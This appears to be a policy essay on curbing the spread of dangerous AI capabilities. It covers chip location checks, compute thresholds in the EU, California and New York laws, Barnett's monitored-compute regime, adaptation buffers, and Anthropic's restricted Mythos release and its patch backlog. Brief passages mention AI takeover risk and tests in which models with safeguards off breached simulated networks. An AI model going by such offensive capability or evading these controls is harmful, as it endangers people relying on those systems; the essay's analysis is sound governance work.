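The chips could also report their location. A trusted computer at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the response. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the response but can't speed it up. Measurements from several places would show roughly which country the chip is in, and it could switch itself off if it left the permitted area.

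Hendrycks and colleagues think manufacturers could add this to some existing chips by updating the firmware, the low-level software that controls them, but they don't claim it would be perfectly secure. Barnett wants it built into the next generation of chips and always switched on, since an owner could otherwise disable it before moving the chip. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent chips in large data centres, which governments can track more easily.

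Toner thinks chip controls can realistically limit how many players can build the very largest clusters, but are useless for stopping someone from setting up eight GPUs in a basement. Kimi K3 needs about eighteen GPUs.

### Laws that apply above a certain size

Several laws pick out the AI developers they cover by training compute, revenue or both.

| Law | Where the main duties begin | Provision for revision |
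|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission can change the threshold as methods and hardware improve, and can designate models below it |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties also require revenue above $500 million a year | A state department recommends changes every year, but the legislature has to adopt them |
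| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same compute and revenue thresholds | A new oversight office publishes yearly reports |

Illinois SB 315 also selects developers by size. Such rules are easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, adds that they spare regulators from overseeing companies that pose little threat. But the rules assume that dangerous systems are the ones trained with large amounts of compute, and the compute needed for any particular capability falls as methods improve.

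Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold in California and New York. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a new developer can reach the same capability below the threshold after 2.1 years. At the sixteenfold rate in MIRI's median estimate, it takes ten months.

This has already happened with ordinary capabilities. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5, yet Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the EU threshold. GPT-5 itself may have been below the American threshold. The European Commission could still designate Kimi K2.5 based on its capabilities, but California's compute test has no such exception.

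Legislators could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, they would have to lower it to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations after four years to keep covering a capability that needs 10²⁶ today. At $2 per chip-hour, that much computing costs about $1.7 million. The law would then apply to thousands of organisations, most of them harmless, and, some years later, to individuals. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues call this impractical and undesirable in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They think rules aimed at whichever models are strongest at the time may remain workable, but those rules would let older capabilities spread.

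Revenue tests have a different weakness. They apply only to companies that can afford to comply, which is fair to start-ups, but they miss a developer that builds a dangerous model at low cost and has few customers. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed part of the problem by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing had cost more than $5 million. Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, but even that was too high to cover AlphaFold.

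### Controlling chips, weights and research

Hendrycks and colleagues want to deny terrorists and small hostile states access to AI that could help them carry out mass attacks. Besides tracking chips, they would have developers guard the weights of dangerous models and stop users from misusing hosted ones. They don't expect companies to keep out a superpower's intelligence services, because the necessary precautions would drive away many foreign researchers at American laboratories. They fear the public release of dangerous weights more than theft by China, since a release would give terrorists a permanent copy.

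They argue that limiting compute limits what hostile groups can do, and cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its benchmark performance. The models in their chart span roughly a thousandfold range of compute. A threefold gain in efficiency moves a model only about a sixth of the way along that range on their logarithmic scale, so the correlation can stay high while the price of a given capability drops quickly.

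Toner objects that bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure require a fixed level of AI capability, and that controls would have to become more invasive every year to keep that level out of reach. Supporters can reply that most terrorist groups are poor and technically weak, so even imperfect controls would stop many of them for a while. Toner agrees that delay is valuable. In her experience, many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders a head start, which is close to her own view. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to keep models capable of enabling such attacks out of reach indefinitely.

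Barnett addresses a different danger, AI that could itself cause a catastrophe or help build a successor that could. In the regime he describes, governments would ban training runs above a certain size, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and check one another's compliance. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

The restrictions on research are the most intrusive part, but the limit would not last long without them. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100 times the compute anyone could use unnoticed. That margin would disappear after 4.2 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and after 1.7 years if it improved sixteenfold a year. If the restrictions slowed improvement to 1.5-fold a year (an invented figure), the margin would last more than eleven years.

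Enforcing them would mean tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Barnett thinks this might be feasible because relatively few people can advance the frontier, although AI that does the research itself would make enforcement much harder. Governments might also refuse to let a rival inspect military data centres. He replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

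For now, Barnett proposes only that governments track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and develop ways to monitor how data centres use their chips, so that a later government could still impose a limit if it wanted one. These measures are modest, but they could also help a government that wanted control for worse reasons.

### Using the delay to prepare

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do, and can prepare. For cyber attacks, a government might help power and water companies rework their security and plan for recovery. For biological attacks, it might expand the screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many viruses.

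Companies can extend a buffer by holding back open releases for months or years, and researchers can start it earlier by forecasting the capability sooner, for instance by testing how much a model helps novices with dangerous biology. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of giving meaningful help.

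Bernardi and colleagues set out more systematically what can be done in that time. They describe harm from AI as a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, and that use causes an initial harm and then wider damage. Most proposals for advanced AI focus on development and spread. Adaptation focuses on the later steps, by making harmful use harder, making an attempt more likely to fail, or limiting the damage when one succeeds. Adapting to cyberterrorism could mean improving the detection of intruders, strengthening defensive software, and keeping spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

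The effects of these three measures multiply, so if each one stops half of what reaches it, the expected damage falls to an eighth. In the earlier worked example, though, the number of actors who can afford the capability triples each year. If attacks grew in proportion, the increase would cancel that reduction in less than two years, so adaptation has to continue for as long as the capability keeps spreading.

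The main objection to relying on adaptation is that people adapt slowly. England's hospitals had two warnings and almost two months to prepare for WannaCry, but it still disrupted some of them. Bernardi and colleagues agree that adaptation usually needs deliberate planning, and they present it as a complement to controls on AI. As an example, they attribute the fall in pedestrian deaths in Britain partly to speed limits and road-safety campaigns. But cars took decades to become common, whereas an open-weight model can follow the frontier within months.

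Toner concedes that buffers may be too short if AI advances very fast, or if a new technique suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse, since people have long experience of new tools reaching bad actors. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI takeover, because people have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

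### The price of control and the case for openness

Kapoor and Narayanan also favour adaptation, which they call resilience, but they say more about the drawbacks of the alternative. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses the normal democratic process. Chip export controls seem modest to them. A serious attempt to stop capabilities from spreading would go much further, with licences for new models, a ban on some open weights and limits on what researchers may publish. Each new digital technology could also bring a demand for more powers, whereas nuclear controls did not have to be rebuilt every few years.

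They expect such controls to gain a few months at most. If a country relies on the controls and neglects its defences, a single advance that makes training much cheaper could suddenly expose it. For cyber security, they cite automated tools that for years have found software flaws faster than any human can. Those tools are free to everyone, yet defenders have gained more from them because they know their own systems better than attackers do.

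The comparison with those tools is only partly reassuring, because they find flaws, whereas Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April 2026, completed an entire simulated attack on a company network. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

A harder objection is that, by their own account, resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is not known for competence at this. Restricting a few companies is easier for officials. If this is right, the realistic alternative to crude controls may be very little protection. They reply that governments have to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, because this will not be the last dangerous technology.

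In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard goes further and opposes any licensing of model development. He argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer, can always be put to harmful use, so the only way to guarantee safety is to let the public use it only through a restricted service. He says this would give the few people with full access enormous power over everyone else. He thought in 2023 that any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford the roughly $100 million needed to train such a model, and that volunteers could train one by pooling their gaming PCs.

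Howard would regulate how people use AI models, but not how they develop them. He expects people with good intentions to outnumber and outwit those with bad ones. This is plausible for fraud or disinformation, but much less so where a single attacker could kill a great many people before anyone responds. Howard's answer is to secure the things such an attacker would need. He writes that even making every benchtop DNA printer safe would be a smaller and less invasive job than restricting all the world's computers. He is probably right that this is a smaller job, but someone would have to finish it before a dangerous model was released.

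Pan and Cheng would instead tax AI products by how much they could add to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The tax would give developers a reason to add safeguards or restrict their most dangerous models, and would help pay for detecting weapons programmes. Developers could reduce their bill by building tools for inspectors. The tax would be hard to enforce on a developer who releases model weights for free from a country outside the scheme. Pan and Cheng would put tariffs and export controls on countries and companies that don't take part, as economists have proposed for climate policy. These measures might persuade a large company to join but wouldn't affect an anonymous one.

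### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing so they could repair important software first. Logan Graham, who leads the company's testing of dangerous capabilities, said people should prepare for such abilities to be broadly available in "6, 12, 24 months", according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*. This early access was an adaptation buffer in practice, though a private company ran it.

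Organisations that could fix their own code made quick progress. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May 22 report on the project's first weeks, says the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find in a previous version. Customers of a separate Anthropic product, which used a weaker public model, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

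The situation was different for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Several maintainers told the company that they were overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average excludes flaws that maintainers had not yet patched.

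Anthropic gave other reasons for the low number. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had not passed. Some projects also release patches without announcing them. The 90-day period should have mattered less by the autumn, but the numbers barely changed.

| Date of count | Flaws Anthropic said it had found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 26,153 | 202 |
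| November 2026 | 37,966 | 217 |

The September count comes from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The November count comes from his later analysis, as reported by Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. He used Anthropic's public records.

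Maintainers had fixed 217, or about 4%, of the roughly 5,100 confirmed reports they had received. Those fixes are only 0.6% of all the flaws found, but most of the flaws were still waiting for a person to check them, so maintainers had not yet heard about them. The count also seems to leave out repairs that partners made to their own products, since Mozilla's 271 alone exceed it. Still, the number of fixes rose by only 15 between the two counts. At that pace, maintainers would need over fifty years to clear the 4,866 reports that were still open.

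Checking the reports took up much of the available time. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them, and launched a tool that let maintainers scan their own code and sort the results. Both steps moved more of the checking onto volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. He concluded that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as minor.

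Some experts doubted the project from the start. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Anthropic had already argued that publishing those details before people installed the patches would endanger them. Both positions on disclosure are reasonable, but without the details, outsiders can't yet judge how dangerous most of the unrepaired flaws are.

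How long the buffer lasted depends on what counts as comparable ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, sixteen days after the announcement. Both models substantially exceeded the earlier trend in the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In late May, Anthropic said it intended to release Mythos "in the coming weeks", as TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* reported. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards. So customers of hosted models waited between two and nine weeks for something similar, which came with restrictions on misuse.

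People who wanted a model without those restrictions waited longer. In July, Kimi K3 could not yet develop the hardest exploits. By October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability, which put it level with those of March or April. That range is too wide to show whether GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos. But it could already turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, so the shortest of Graham's three periods seems about right for at least some of Mythos's abilities.

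Six months was enough for Mozilla but too short for most of the volunteers. An open-source patch also has to reach the products that contain the code. One flaw that Mythos found, since patched, was in an encryption library that runs on billions of devices.

On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two newer OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards off, had broken into a much better defended simulated network in every completed run. The testers had not planted a way in. Another buffer had therefore begun while maintainers still had thousands of reports left from the first one.
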